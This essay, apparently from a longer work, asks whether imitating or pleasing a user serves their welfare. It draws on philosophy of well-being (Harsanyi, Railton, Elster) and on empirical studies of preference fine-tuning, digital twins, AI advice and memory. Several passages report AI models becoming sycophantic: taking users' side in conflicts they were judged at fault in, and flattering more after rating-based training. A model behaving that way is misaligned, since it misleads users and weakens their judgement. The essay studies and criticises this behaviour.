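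Suppose a young man who has grown up in a monastery could leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life, so he chooses to stay, though he might well be happier as a gardener. Cases like his led philosophers to ask what people would want if they were informed.

Lonnie's case alone doesn't require this step. He presumably wants milk because he thinks it will settle his stomach, and he wants his stomach settled for its own sake, or nearly so. If only such basic desires count, the theory already implies that he should drink clear liquids, without appeal to an imaginary adviser. The same goes for the gin drinker and the woman with the cough. This approach works less well for the monk, who has never formed a desire about gardening.

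Harsanyi also defended informed preferences in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He distinguishes a person's *manifest* preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. Harsanyi's later paper describes a man called Ron who has pneumonia and asks for a drug that will not work against it. Ron's manifest preference is for that drug, but his true preference is for the one that works.

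Harsanyi thinks that appealing to true preferences still leaves each person as the final judge of their own good. In his view, saying that someone wants something bad for them means that it conflicts with what they want at a deeper level. He gives the example of Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. Another patient might make the opposite choice, and Harsanyi would accept either choice if the patient had considered it carefully. When adding up preferences across a society, however, Harsanyi excludes those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they are true preferences.

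In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that satisfying a preference, even a well-informed one, does not in itself make someone better off. People rank options by everything that matters to them, including their children and their principles, so their rankings are not only about their own good. Preferences are at most evidence of welfare, and they are good evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves, know the relevant facts and judge well.

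Hausman's view suits a personal assistant better than rival views do, because it lets a person's preferences count for a lot on one subject and very little on another. The woman is a very reliable source on drowsiness but a poor one on the cause of her cough. A model that imitates her reproduces everything she says with equal confidence, whereas an assistant that treated her writing as evidence would have to assess how she could know each thing.

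Objective accounts drop all or nearly all of the link to preference and hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports these accounts with Aristotle's point that we want things because we think they are good, not the other way round. Its hardest case for informed-desire theories is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this life is best for her. Others take the example as proof that what a well-informed person wants most may not be what is best for her.

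Critics usually call objective accounts elitist, since these accounts may imply that opera is good for a man who will only ever enjoy football. One compromise is that the items on the list benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Hedonism, the view that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, avoids the charge of elitism, but it implies that a pleasant illusion could be as good for someone as the real thing. The encyclopedia notes that none of these theories settles whether anyone may interfere with people's choices for their own good.

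The theories of welfare all give nearly the same advice about the woman's cough. Health is on every objective list, coughing is unpleasant, and she wants it to stop. People who build assistants can therefore handle many cases like hers without deciding which theory is true.

### Can anyone be fully informed?

Choosing between remedies is much easier than choosing between lives, and full-information accounts have to cover both. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no adviser could know enough to compare all the lives a person might lead. Reading about a life does not convey what it is like to live it, so the adviser would apparently have to live each one, but living one changes what the next is like.

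The monk, for example, has never known another life, and that is part of what his life is like. An adviser who remembers ten happy years as a gardener cannot experience the monastery in that way. He could forget the garden before entering the monastery, but he eventually has to remember both lives to compare them, and he will then judge the monk's innocence as someone who has lost it.

Railton had a partial reply to such worries before Sobel wrote. We can say fairly definitely how someone's wants would change if they learned one fact, as Lonnie's would if he learned what milk would do to him. Full information could be reached through a long series of such small steps if their order doesn't affect the result, though Railton concedes that this is a big "if". He also allows that Lonnie-Plus may find several sets of wants equally appealing. In that case there is more than one best thing for Lonnie,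 which doesn't seem absurd.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questioned whether the idealized self still speaks for the person. Someone who could vividly imagine every possible life, including the most boring and the most cruel, would need an unusually open and steady character. Gaining that character might turn them into someone whose advice the original person had no particular reason to accept, even though the two share a past.

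Railton's third step helps a little, because Lonnie-Plus advises on Lonnie's situation instead of passing on his own tastes. But Lonnie-Plus still has to care about the right things, and Rosati asks what guarantees that he does. The same question applies to Gwern's claim that users can trust a faithful copy as much as they trust themselves. A copy with one extra fact is still very close to the woman, but after a full course in pharmacology and a thousand imagined lives, it may no longer be enough like her to deserve that trust.

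David Velleman objects in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same facts can reach a person as statistics, pictures or stories, and each version may leave them wanting something different. The instruction to inform someone "fully" does not determine which version to use. Whether the woman rings her surgery, for example, may depend on which true statement about her tablets she hears.

One way to reduce this problem is to look for choices that stay the same however the facts are honestly presented. No accurate description of petrol will make the drinker want it with tonic, and an honest account of dehydration is unlikely to make Lonnie choose milk again. If the choice changes with the wording, the person may have no definite informed preference. An assistant should then give both descriptions, because picking one would amount to choosing for the user.

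The essay *On the limits of idealized values* revises its writer's earlier best guess that what people should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value. The writer now thinks that, without some strong assumptions about how people would turn out, this idea cannot provide the authoritative standard that many hope for. Someone can accept that conclusion about the foundations of ethics and still refuse the petrol in the earlier example.

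All of these objections become stronger the more the adviser differs from the actual person. They are serious for anyone who wants a model to plan a user's whole life. But closing an information gap usually only requires asking whether one fact would change what the user wants, and she can often answer that herself once she has heard the fact.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the political theorist Jon Elster uses the fox to question every theory that judges outcomes by how well they satisfy people's wants. By such a theory, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them. Elster calls wants that form in this way *adaptive preferences*.

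The fox has a false belief about how the grapes taste, but many adaptive preferences involve no such mistake. A woman who spent twenty years caring for her parents might write to friends that she was never one for travel. She knows what flights cost and has seen photographs of Lisbon. If she stopped wanting to go because she never could, learning more about Lisbon probably won't bring the wish back, though a free fortnight there might. A model trained to imitate her emails would turn down a friend's invitation to go, just as she would.

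Full information doesn't clearly solve this. Her idealized self would know how she came to lose interest and could imagine the trip vividly, so it might want her actual self to try it. But it would also start from the wants of someone who gave up travelling long ago, and might be just as resigned.

Elster thinks a theory of informed preferences can account for changes of preference through learning, but not through habit or resignation. To tell these apart, he considers a farm worker who prefers the countryside but comes to prefer the city after moving there. Moving back should not undo the change if he has learned what city life is like, but if he has merely got used to the city, he will get used to the country again. The test isn't perfect, because addiction can also change people permanently.

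One remedy would be to let people try the alternatives without committing themselves, though Elster sees a drawback. People who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would know more when choosing between town and country, but he thinks they would have "less substance as persons".

Some preferences move in the opposite direction. Elster mentions someone who would rather be in London whenever he is in Paris, and in Paris whenever he is in London. A delegate trained on the emails he wrote in Paris would arrange a move to London, and once there he would want to be back in Paris.

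An assistant that knows about only one period of a person's life cannot apply Elster's test, because it hasn't seen what the person wants in other circumstances. It could easily make the reverse mistake and treat ordinary contentment as damage, when the woman who doesn't travel may just like her garden. The most it can reasonably do is mention that the trip is now possible, perhaps suggest a weekend first, and accept her answer.

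### What should an AI system align with?

AI researchers have to make these distinctions when they decide what a system should aim for. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) sets out six possible targets, which lead to noticeably different behaviour when the woman asks an assistant to order loratadine for her cough.

| Target | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Order loratadine |
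| Expressed intentions | Order loratadine in the form and amount she evidently meant |
| Revealed preferences | Order whatever her past purchases suggest she would pick |
| Informed preferences | Tell her that her tablets can cause a cough, because she would want to act on that |
| Interests | Tell her, even if she would prefer not to hear about side effects |
| Values | Tell her, and respect her right to decide |

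Gabriel finds problems with each target. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions avoid that problem, but people can intend something because they are misinformed. Revealed preferences cover only choices people have faced, so they provide little guidance in emergencies. People also prefer things that harm them and sometimes wish harm on others. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people may want less after a life of misfortune because they have become reconciled to it.

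Informed preferences remove many errors, but a system cannot learn them by observation alone, because someone has to decide how to correct the preferences that people's behaviour shows. Gabriel adds that a well-informed person can still want to harm themselves or others. A system guided by the user's interests handles self-harm better, and most people agree on core goods such as health, security and relationships. But stealing might be in someone's interest, so interests alone are not enough. Gabriel favours moral principles that combine the user's direction with objective limits. He also argues that no amount of data about what people do or believe can settle what a system ought to do, because people may be mistaken.

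*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". For example, someone can click on a link without benefiting from it or approving of the choice on reflection. Writers agree less about what should replace revealed preferences. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely means to something else.

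This definition gives imitation a useful role. The woman wants loratadine only as a means to an end, but her emails may show that she turns down anything that would make her less alert with her grandchildren. That is a value by this definition, and it would still apply if she learned that she was wrong about the pollen. A system that took such criteria from her writing, but not her theories about the cough, would keep the most reliable part of imitation.

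Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences altogether as the target, at least for general-purpose assistants. They accept informed preferences as a partial improvement, but people's values also change through drift, deliberate effort or a new way of life, and these changes don't make their preferences any better informed. A system that served only current preferences might also start to shift them in undesirable ways. The paper proposes that an assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, which for a general-purpose system means the ideal of a good assistant.

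They argue that preference fine-tuning already works somewhat like this, despite its name. The people who compare answers usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which reply they would want for themselves. Their choices teach the model a standard for such answers.

In this ideal, a good assistant does not assume that it knows what the user wants, or that a preference from one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It gives weight to the user's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and respects other people's values too. Such an assistant would tell the woman about her tablets because she values her health more than loratadine.

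Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also separate learning a user's preferences from learning how to help in light of them. This separation is probably right, and it is close to the distinction between a ghostwriter and an adviser. A model can learn the preferences from a person's writing, but the standards of good assistance have to come from elsewhere. Theories of welfare are still necessary under this proposal, because the people who set those standards need some idea of what would do the user good to decide when an assistant should raise something the user never asked about.

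### True by definition, or open to test?

The thesis is that an accurate imitation of a user's writing may not help when the user lacks information that would change the best decision. How much of this needs evidence depends on which theory of welfare one adopts.

If welfare means getting what one chooses, the thesis is false by definition. The woman would have ordered an antihistamine, so ordering one is best for her, and a perfect copy of her would do exactly that. But this theory also implies that petrol is good for the man who chooses to drink it because he thinks it is gin, which is reason enough to reject the theory.

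On a full-information account like Harsanyi's or Railton's, what is good for the woman is what her informed self would want for her, so the central part of the thesis is true by definition. If knowing about the tablets would make her want to see a doctor instead of taking an antihistamine, then a copy that orders the antihistamine has given her something worse. Studies could not refute this, only show how often users are in this position and how much they lose by it.

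Hedonism and objective accounts imply that a perfect copy *could* fail its user, because pleasure and health don't depend on what anyone would choose, but they don't guarantee that the informed choice will turn out better. After learning about the side effect, the woman might switch to a new drug and feel worse, or worry so much about her medicines that she would have been happier with the cough. A theory that counts only her basic desires doesn't guarantee a better outcome either, since it takes medical evidence to know which remedy will stop the cough.

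On Hausman's view, nearly everything is a matter of evidence, including how far to trust the woman's own preferences. The view doesn't rule out imitation in advance, because people's preferences may be the best evidence anyone has on many subjects. Testing the thesis therefore requires a measure of benefit that doesn't come from the user's preferences, whether actual or informed. For the woman, someone would have to check whether she is still coughing a few months later.

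## Do people reward the answers that do them good?

Someone would have to wait three months to find out whether the woman is still coughing by then, but she can say in a minute which of two answers she likes better, and preference fine-tuning can learn from her choice straight away.

Ratings also avoid the main weakness of imitation, which is that it penalizes answers for mentioning anything she would not have written herself. If she reads one answer that compares antihistamines and another that suggests asking her doctor about the tablets, and prefers the second, training makes answers like it more likely, even though she could never have written it.

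Whether ratings close the information gap therefore depends on which answers she rewards. People can often recognize a good answer they couldn't have produced, or they would gain little from asking questions. But she rates the answer before acting on it, while she still blames the pollen.

One standard method of preference fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), turns each such choice into a loss:

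loss = −log σ(β log[m(y₁)/m₀(y₁)] − β log[m(y₂)/m₀(y₂)])

Here y₁ is the answer the person preferred and y₂ the one they rejected. The model gives an answer probability m during training and gave it m₀ before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training moves the model from its starting point. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the loss falls to 0.49. The formula does not depend on whether the preferred answer was true, or on what happened to the person who followed it.

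### PRISM-X: four models, compared blind

Researchers often test personalized preference fine-tuning on simulated users. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead went back to people who had contributed to an earlier dataset, PRISM. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries had described their values and what they wanted from AI, and had rated various models' answers to their own questions. About two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which.

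The generic model was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The pooled model was the same model after DPO on the ratings of all the PRISM participants. The individually tuned model was trained on the same ratings, but it also received a short numerical code for each participant along with their questions. Its training combined two versions of the DPO loss. One used the participant's own code, so that the code could record what was distinctive about their ratings, and the other used a generic code, so that the model also learned what people have in common. The prompted model was not trained on the ratings. Its input contained either the participant's demographic details alone or those details and a summary that GPT-4o had written from their past conversations and ratings.

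Participants discussed four subjects: anything they liked, something that reflected their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. For each subject, they typed one message, saw an answer from each of four models, and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the generic model |
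|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

People clearly preferred models that had learned from ratings, but learning from a participant's own ratings added little to learning from everyone's. The individually tuned model led the pooled one by 1.46 points out of 100, and when participants ranked the models after talking to them, the difference between these two was too small to distinguish from chance. Asked hypothetically, participants said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the individually tuned model, and 33 cents more for the pooled one, than for the generic model.

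Kirk and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the small margin. If people came back with the same kinds of question as two years earlier, the pooled model may already have learned what people who ask such questions tend to like. The prompted model's poor result is weaker evidence. The researchers used small open models and did not optimize the prompts, so the result is of little use for judging what profiles and memory do in current assistants.

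In a survey after the experiment, participants were much more comfortable with personalization based on explicit judgements, such as stated preferences and ratings, than with systems that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. On average, they rated the acceptability of the explicit methods at 74.2 out of 100 and that of the inferred ones at 52.5. They thought that using their chat history would be useful but would somewhat reduce their autonomy. The survey did not ask about training on private emails, but people seem unlikely to find that more acceptable. There is therefore a good case for ratings on grounds of consent, regardless of which answers they reward.

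### What the ratings rewarded

Participants preferred longer answers. The prompted model's opening answers averaged 262 characters, the generic model's 306 and those of the two tuned models 355. Each additional 100 characters, roughly one sentence, multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individually tuned model still beat the generic one, but the pooled model lost more of its advantage. The prompted model's disadvantage in the rankings was no longer distinguishable from chance.

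The researchers also had a language model grade the style of the answers on 10-point scales. Fine-tuning on ratings raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. It also made answers very slightly less opinionated.

Participants liked all three of the traits that increased, but they liked specificity most. Among answers of the same length, each additional point of specificity went with a rating about 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the size of each increase suggests that the tuned models gained about 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking, though this is only a rough estimate because the figures are associations. The larger gain from specificity is still a point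 in favour of ratings, because a good adviser should give concrete, tailored advice. But specific advice can also be wrong, and a detailed comparison of loratadine and cetirizine would score well on specificity.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) asked whether people reward what they say they want. They used the original PRISM data, in which 1,396 participants stated how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. On average, participants rated the importance of "factual and informative" at 89 out of 100 and safety at 81. But among answers to the same question, word count was the feature most strongly associated with a high rating, although the survey had not mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, while cautious phrases made almost no difference.

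Longer answers also seemed more factual to participants. Numbers and names, a rough sign of how much information a text contains, had almost no such effect. The woman with the cough needs a fact that fits into one sentence, but a short reply telling her to ask about the tablets would start at a disadvantage against three paragraphs on pollen, which might even seem better informed. The PRISM models had instructions to stay under 50 words, though, so people who prefer 60 words to 40 may not prefer two pages to one.

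What people said they wanted was also informative about what they preferred. Participants who gave a quality such as factuality high priority put no detectable extra weight on the text features that Chen and colleagues had chosen to represent it, but they did favour models that *other* participants had perceived as strong in that quality. Part of the apparent mismatch therefore comes from how crudely word counts and phrase lists capture such qualities. People who explicitly asked for shorter answers in some conversations also gave length less weight when rating answers in others.

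Knowing these things about a person hardly improved predictions of what they would choose. A simple model of everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding people's written feedback from other conversations, the most useful personal information, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's ratings raised it by 1.11. People did differ in stable ways, particularly in how much they liked long answers, but half of them had held six conversations or fewer, too few to measure one person's tastes well. This result agrees with the small margin in PRISM-X, but the two studies draw on the same participants, so they are not independent. Neither study checked whether the answers people liked were correct.

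### Can a digital twin do the rating?

Real ratings cost people time, so developers are tempted to collect them from simulated users. Kirk and colleagues ran their experiment again with a digital twin of each participant. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographic details, their description of their values and their wishes for AI, and had it rank the four models as that person would. They compared the rankings with a measure called Kendall's tau:

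τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / 6

Four models make six pairs. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones give 0 on average.

Twins that read the participant's conversations before ranking the models scored 0.22, which means they agreed with their humans on about 61% of pairs. Twins that held their own conversations with the models scored 0.11, or about 56% of pairs. Kirk and colleagues also measured the participants' own consistency by comparing each person's ranking with the order implied by their ratings. It was 0.57, or about 79% of pairs. That ceiling is fairly low, considering that people gave the ratings and the rankings in the same session. A person's favourite model was the same on both measures only 69% of the time.

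Across the whole group, the twins' preferences among the four models correlated with the humans' at 0.98 or higher. Other digital twins also describe groups better than individuals.

The twins also behaved differently from real participants. In their own conversations, they ranked the first-listed model best 45% of the time and the last-listed model best 7% of the time, although the order was random. They talked about universal basic income and remote work, while real participants also brought up abortion and immigration. They flattered the assistant more, scoring 3.4 for sycophancy on a 10-point scale, compared with 1.2 for humans. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since built more advanced simulators. But if the woman's twin behaved like these, a developer who tuned an assistant to please it would be tuning for a user more agreeable than she is.

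### Choosing an answer with a purpose in mind

The same person may prefer different answers for different purposes. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied the personal questions people bring to language models, such as whether to leave a job. They call an answer *oracular* if it supplies the interpretation, the decision or the finished wording. Other answers leave the judgement to the user and help with facts, options or questions.

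The researchers used DPO to train four small open models to give fewer oracular answers. They showed 198 people ten prompts each, with the original model's answer and a less oracular one side by side. One group chose the answer they preferred, and picked the less oracular one 46% of the time. The other group, who had to imagine that they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and develop their own interpretation, picked it 53% of the time.

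Both figures are close to an even split. The researchers' significance test treated each person's ten choices as if they came from ten different people, so the 53% may not really differ from half. The instruction to the second group came close to describing the less oracular answer, so some shift was to be expected. It is safer to conclude that people mildly prefer being told what to think, and that this preference weakens when they consider what else they might want from the conversation. People filling in an ordinary rating form are not prompted to consider that.

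Training on ordinary ratings could then remove useful behaviour. Cheng and colleagues scored the retrained models with a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people will rate an answer. The models that had become least oracular received the lowest scores, partly because they asked more clarifying questions, which seem less helpful at the time. Asking the woman when she started her tablets could help her more than anything else in the conversation.

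People's wishes on reflection also differed from their habits. In another part of the research, 52 people let a program analyse their chat histories, then saw how often they had asked for a verdict and how often they had asked for help reaching one. Only 12 had correctly guessed the role in which they used AI most. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would ideally like. Asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 22 leaned towards help reaching their own conclusion, 24 wanted an equal balance, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. They had just read a report on their reliance, which may have influenced these answers.

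A less oracular answer is not necessarily better for everyone, and the researchers did not track which answers led to better decisions. If an assistant only invited the woman to reflect on the cause of her cough, she would think about pollen and miss the side effect. The assistant could instead tell her about the side effect and respect her judgement by leaving the decision to her and her doctor.

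### What happened two or three weeks after the advice

To find out whether advice helps, researchers have to follow up with people after they have had time to use it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomized trial with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Everyone talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. The researchers gave the chatbot eight sets of instructions for the advice conversations, varying how much they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included personal information about the participant. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

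In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, and 59.5% of the control group said the same of suggestions that came up in their conversations about hobbies. More than 60% followed the advice even when the stakes were high. However, *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice if it came with bad justifications.

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being with a single score derived from questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Asked directly whether the advice had made them feel better, the two groups gave similar answers. Giving the chatbot personal information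 raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and slightly improved well-being at the follow-up compared with impersonal advice. But even people who received personalized advice ended up no better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

This result should trouble developers who treat how often users take an assistant's advice as a sign that it is helping. But it does not show that the advice was useless. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial compared advice with a pleasant conversation that also contained suggestions, rather than with no conversation. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice. Some benefits also take longer than three weeks to appear. If the woman had taken part, she might still have been waiting for her doctor's appointment.

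An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people. Suppose one participant in thirty learned a fact that changed their decision and gained a full point on the well-being score, about eleven times the size of the dip after the conversations. One in thirty is about how often Sambara and colleagues found clinicians correcting a false assumption behind a patient's question. The average would rise by only 0.03. The trial's 95% interval for the difference at follow-up ran from −0.07 to 0.04, so the researchers could not have ruled out such a benefit. The information gap may well follow this pattern, with nothing to gain in most conversations and a great deal in a few.

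A smaller finding of the trial was that people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. The researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, so the surprise may not have been the reason. An exploratory analysis also linked flattery to following advice. Still, the finding is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to mention what the user hasn't thought of, since it does not suggest that people ignore advice simply because they did not expect it.

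### Flattery and the willingness to apologize

People in a quarrel often don't know how things looked to the other person. A friend might tell them, at some risk to the friendship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how readily 11 leading models take the user's side. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

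Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect readers. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model instructed to either support or criticize them.

People who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic model felt more in the right than people who talked to the critical one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize, take steps to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were one and a half to three times as large in the imagined conflicts. Part of the reason for these effects may be that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

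Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but its effect on their judgement was no weaker.

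This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people can rate an answer higher because it leaves something out. Training a model on these participants' ratings would make it more sycophantic, and the individually tuned and pooled models in PRISM-X had also become more sycophantic. But the rise in PRISM-X was only half a point out of ten, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared a model that took the user's side with one that opposed it. An ordinary assistant may therefore have a much smaller effect on apologies.

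The study also lacked a neutral model for comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, with flattery having little effect. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as support. They measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone apologized or the relationship improved.

Willingness to apologize is also not the same as welfare. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had already judged the participant to be at fault, but no such judgment was available for the real conflicts. Someone who has finally stood up to a bullying brother may be better off not apologizing. Even when an apology is due, it may help the recipient more than the person apologizing, and theories of welfare disagree about whether helping the recipient counts as a benefit to the person apologizing.

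### Asking for the rating later

If people rate advice too early, developers could ask them again later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply. Training would reward delayed outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them like a coach. The assistant would have to explain its disagreements, and users could always overrule it.

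Delayed ratings could supply some of the information that immediate ones lack. The woman might give full marks to a detailed comparison of antihistamines in March, but in June, still coughing, she would probably mark it down, even if she had never learned what was wrong with it. Her later rating provides evidence about the cause of the cough that neither her emails nor her first impression contained.

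Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are hard to train on, because they arrive rarely and many things other than the advice affect them. If the woman's cough fades in July, she may credit the cetirizine when the pollen season has ended, or the reverse. Her feedback alone could not settle this reliably, however much she gave. Feedback from thousands of people with the same cough and the same tablets might, if some of them had received different advice. Placebo-controlled trials used this kind of comparison to show how much the drugs raise the risk of a cough. But that would again be learning from everyone, with little specific to her. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer the early rating, since they earn more when users keep talking.

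A later rating can only reflect what the user can notice. If the woman's blood pressure tablets were causing her cough and an assistant had told her to throw them away, the cough would have stopped. Three months later she would have rated the advice very highly, unable to feel that her blood pressure had gone up.

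## Does knowing more about the user make the help better?

A pharmacist who has never met the woman with the cough knows that ACE inhibitors can cause coughing, but doesn't know that she takes one. A general-purpose assistant is in the same position. Profile prompting can add the fact that she takes ramipril, an ACE inhibitor. It is the main alternative to imitation because the model keeps its own knowledge. The facts can come from a questionnaire, the user's files or a *memory*, a set of notes that the system makes about the user during conversations and adds to the input of later ones.

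A fact about the user helps when it changes how likely the possible causes are. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after learning the fact = odds before × P(fact | tablets are the cause) / P(fact | allergy is the cause)

In the invented cough example, the tablets caused 30% of coughs among people who take them. Suppose only one in ten people with a cough like this takes the tablets, and all coughs not caused by the tablets are allergic. An assistant that knows nothing about the woman should put the chance that tablets caused her cough at 3%. Everyone with a tablet cough takes the tablets, but only about 7% of people with an allergic cough do. Learning that she takes them therefore multiplies the odds by about 14 and raises the chance to 30%.

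The same profile might record that she blames the pollen. People in the example choose antihistamines equally often whichever cause they have. If they also blame pollen equally often, the ratio is 1 and the chance that something other than an allergy is the cause stays at 30%. An assistant that assumed people with an allergy were five times as likely to blame pollen would lower that chance to about 8%, and might leave out the warning about her tablets.

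Information about a user can therefore help an assistant choose which facts unknown to the user are relevant to them, or it can bias the answer towards what they already think. The woman's opinion is still useful because it shows that she doesn't know about the side effect. Some opinions are also good evidence. If she had sneezed through every May for twenty years, an allergy would be more likely.

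### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you*, a randomized trial from Google DeepMind, tested what people notice when a chatbot has more information about them. For five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships, including how to set boundaries or repair a strained friendship. In the control group, the chatbot kept no information from earlier days. In the memory group, it received a summary of the person's earlier sessions. In the survey group, it received a description of the person based on a long questionnaire about personality, life events and hobbies. For example, a high score for "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges".

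The memory and survey groups both rated their chatbot as more personalized than the control group did, with a Cohen's d of 0.67 for the memory group and 0.79 for the survey group. Cohen's d divides a difference by the ordinary variation in people's answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. But neither group found the chatbot more useful, more competent or more appropriate in its replies than the control group did, and neither felt closer to it.

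Participants who kept talking to any of the chatbots came to like it more. Ratings of closeness rose by 0.15 points with each session, and ratings of usefulness and competence by 0.14, at much the same rate in every group. Over the five days, closeness rose by about 0.6 points, while the average difference between the survey and control groups was 0.06. A company that saw its users' ratings rise in the week after it introduced a memory feature could easily credit the feature with an increase that came from familiarity.

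Personalization may even have put people off at first. After the first session, both personalized groups reported being less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the control group (Cohen's d of 0.35 for memory and 0.41 for survey). But the memory chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day and differed from the control chatbot only in its instructions on how to personalize, so the wording of those instructions may explain the difference. By the fifth day, the survey group had made up roughly half of its difference from the control group.

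More encouragingly, while the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice over the five days, the survey group did not. It ended more comfortable than the control group with asking an expert, by 0.29. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person. This matters for the woman because the best help for her ends with a visit to her doctor.

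The trial measured what people thought of the advice and of the chatbot, not whether their relationships improved. It was also designed to detect effects of about 0.3 or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Luettgau and colleagues' trial did follow up on well-being and found only a slight gain from personal information. A profile may also add little to relationship advice, because someone upset about a quarrel will describe it at length. By contrast, the woman wouldn't think to mention her tablets in a conversation about pollen, so a stored note could supply that information.

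### From a conversation to a profile to an answer

To use old conversations to improve an answer, an assistant has to extract facts about the user, pick the relevant ones and use them well. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested each step separately on real people's conversations with chatbots and compared the models' work with human annotators' judgements.

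Extracting facts about users was harder from real conversations than from the synthetic ones researchers often use, and annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the extracted facts. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the doubtful cases. It classed just over half as overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In another 16%, the content of a task had been mistaken for information about the person, as when a fictional cover letter led to a user being recorded as having five years of marketing experience. Many of these errors could be fixed by training a small classifier on the annotators' decisions to flag suspect facts, which the extracting model then revised. In a test on 250 facts, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%.

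The next step was deciding which facts should influence the reply to a particular request. Each annotator marked about 20% of the candidate facts as relevant, while the five large models marked 40% to 60%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question because the answer could "connect to creative processes". After training on the annotators' judgements, Qwen3-4B matched those judgements better than any of the large models did.

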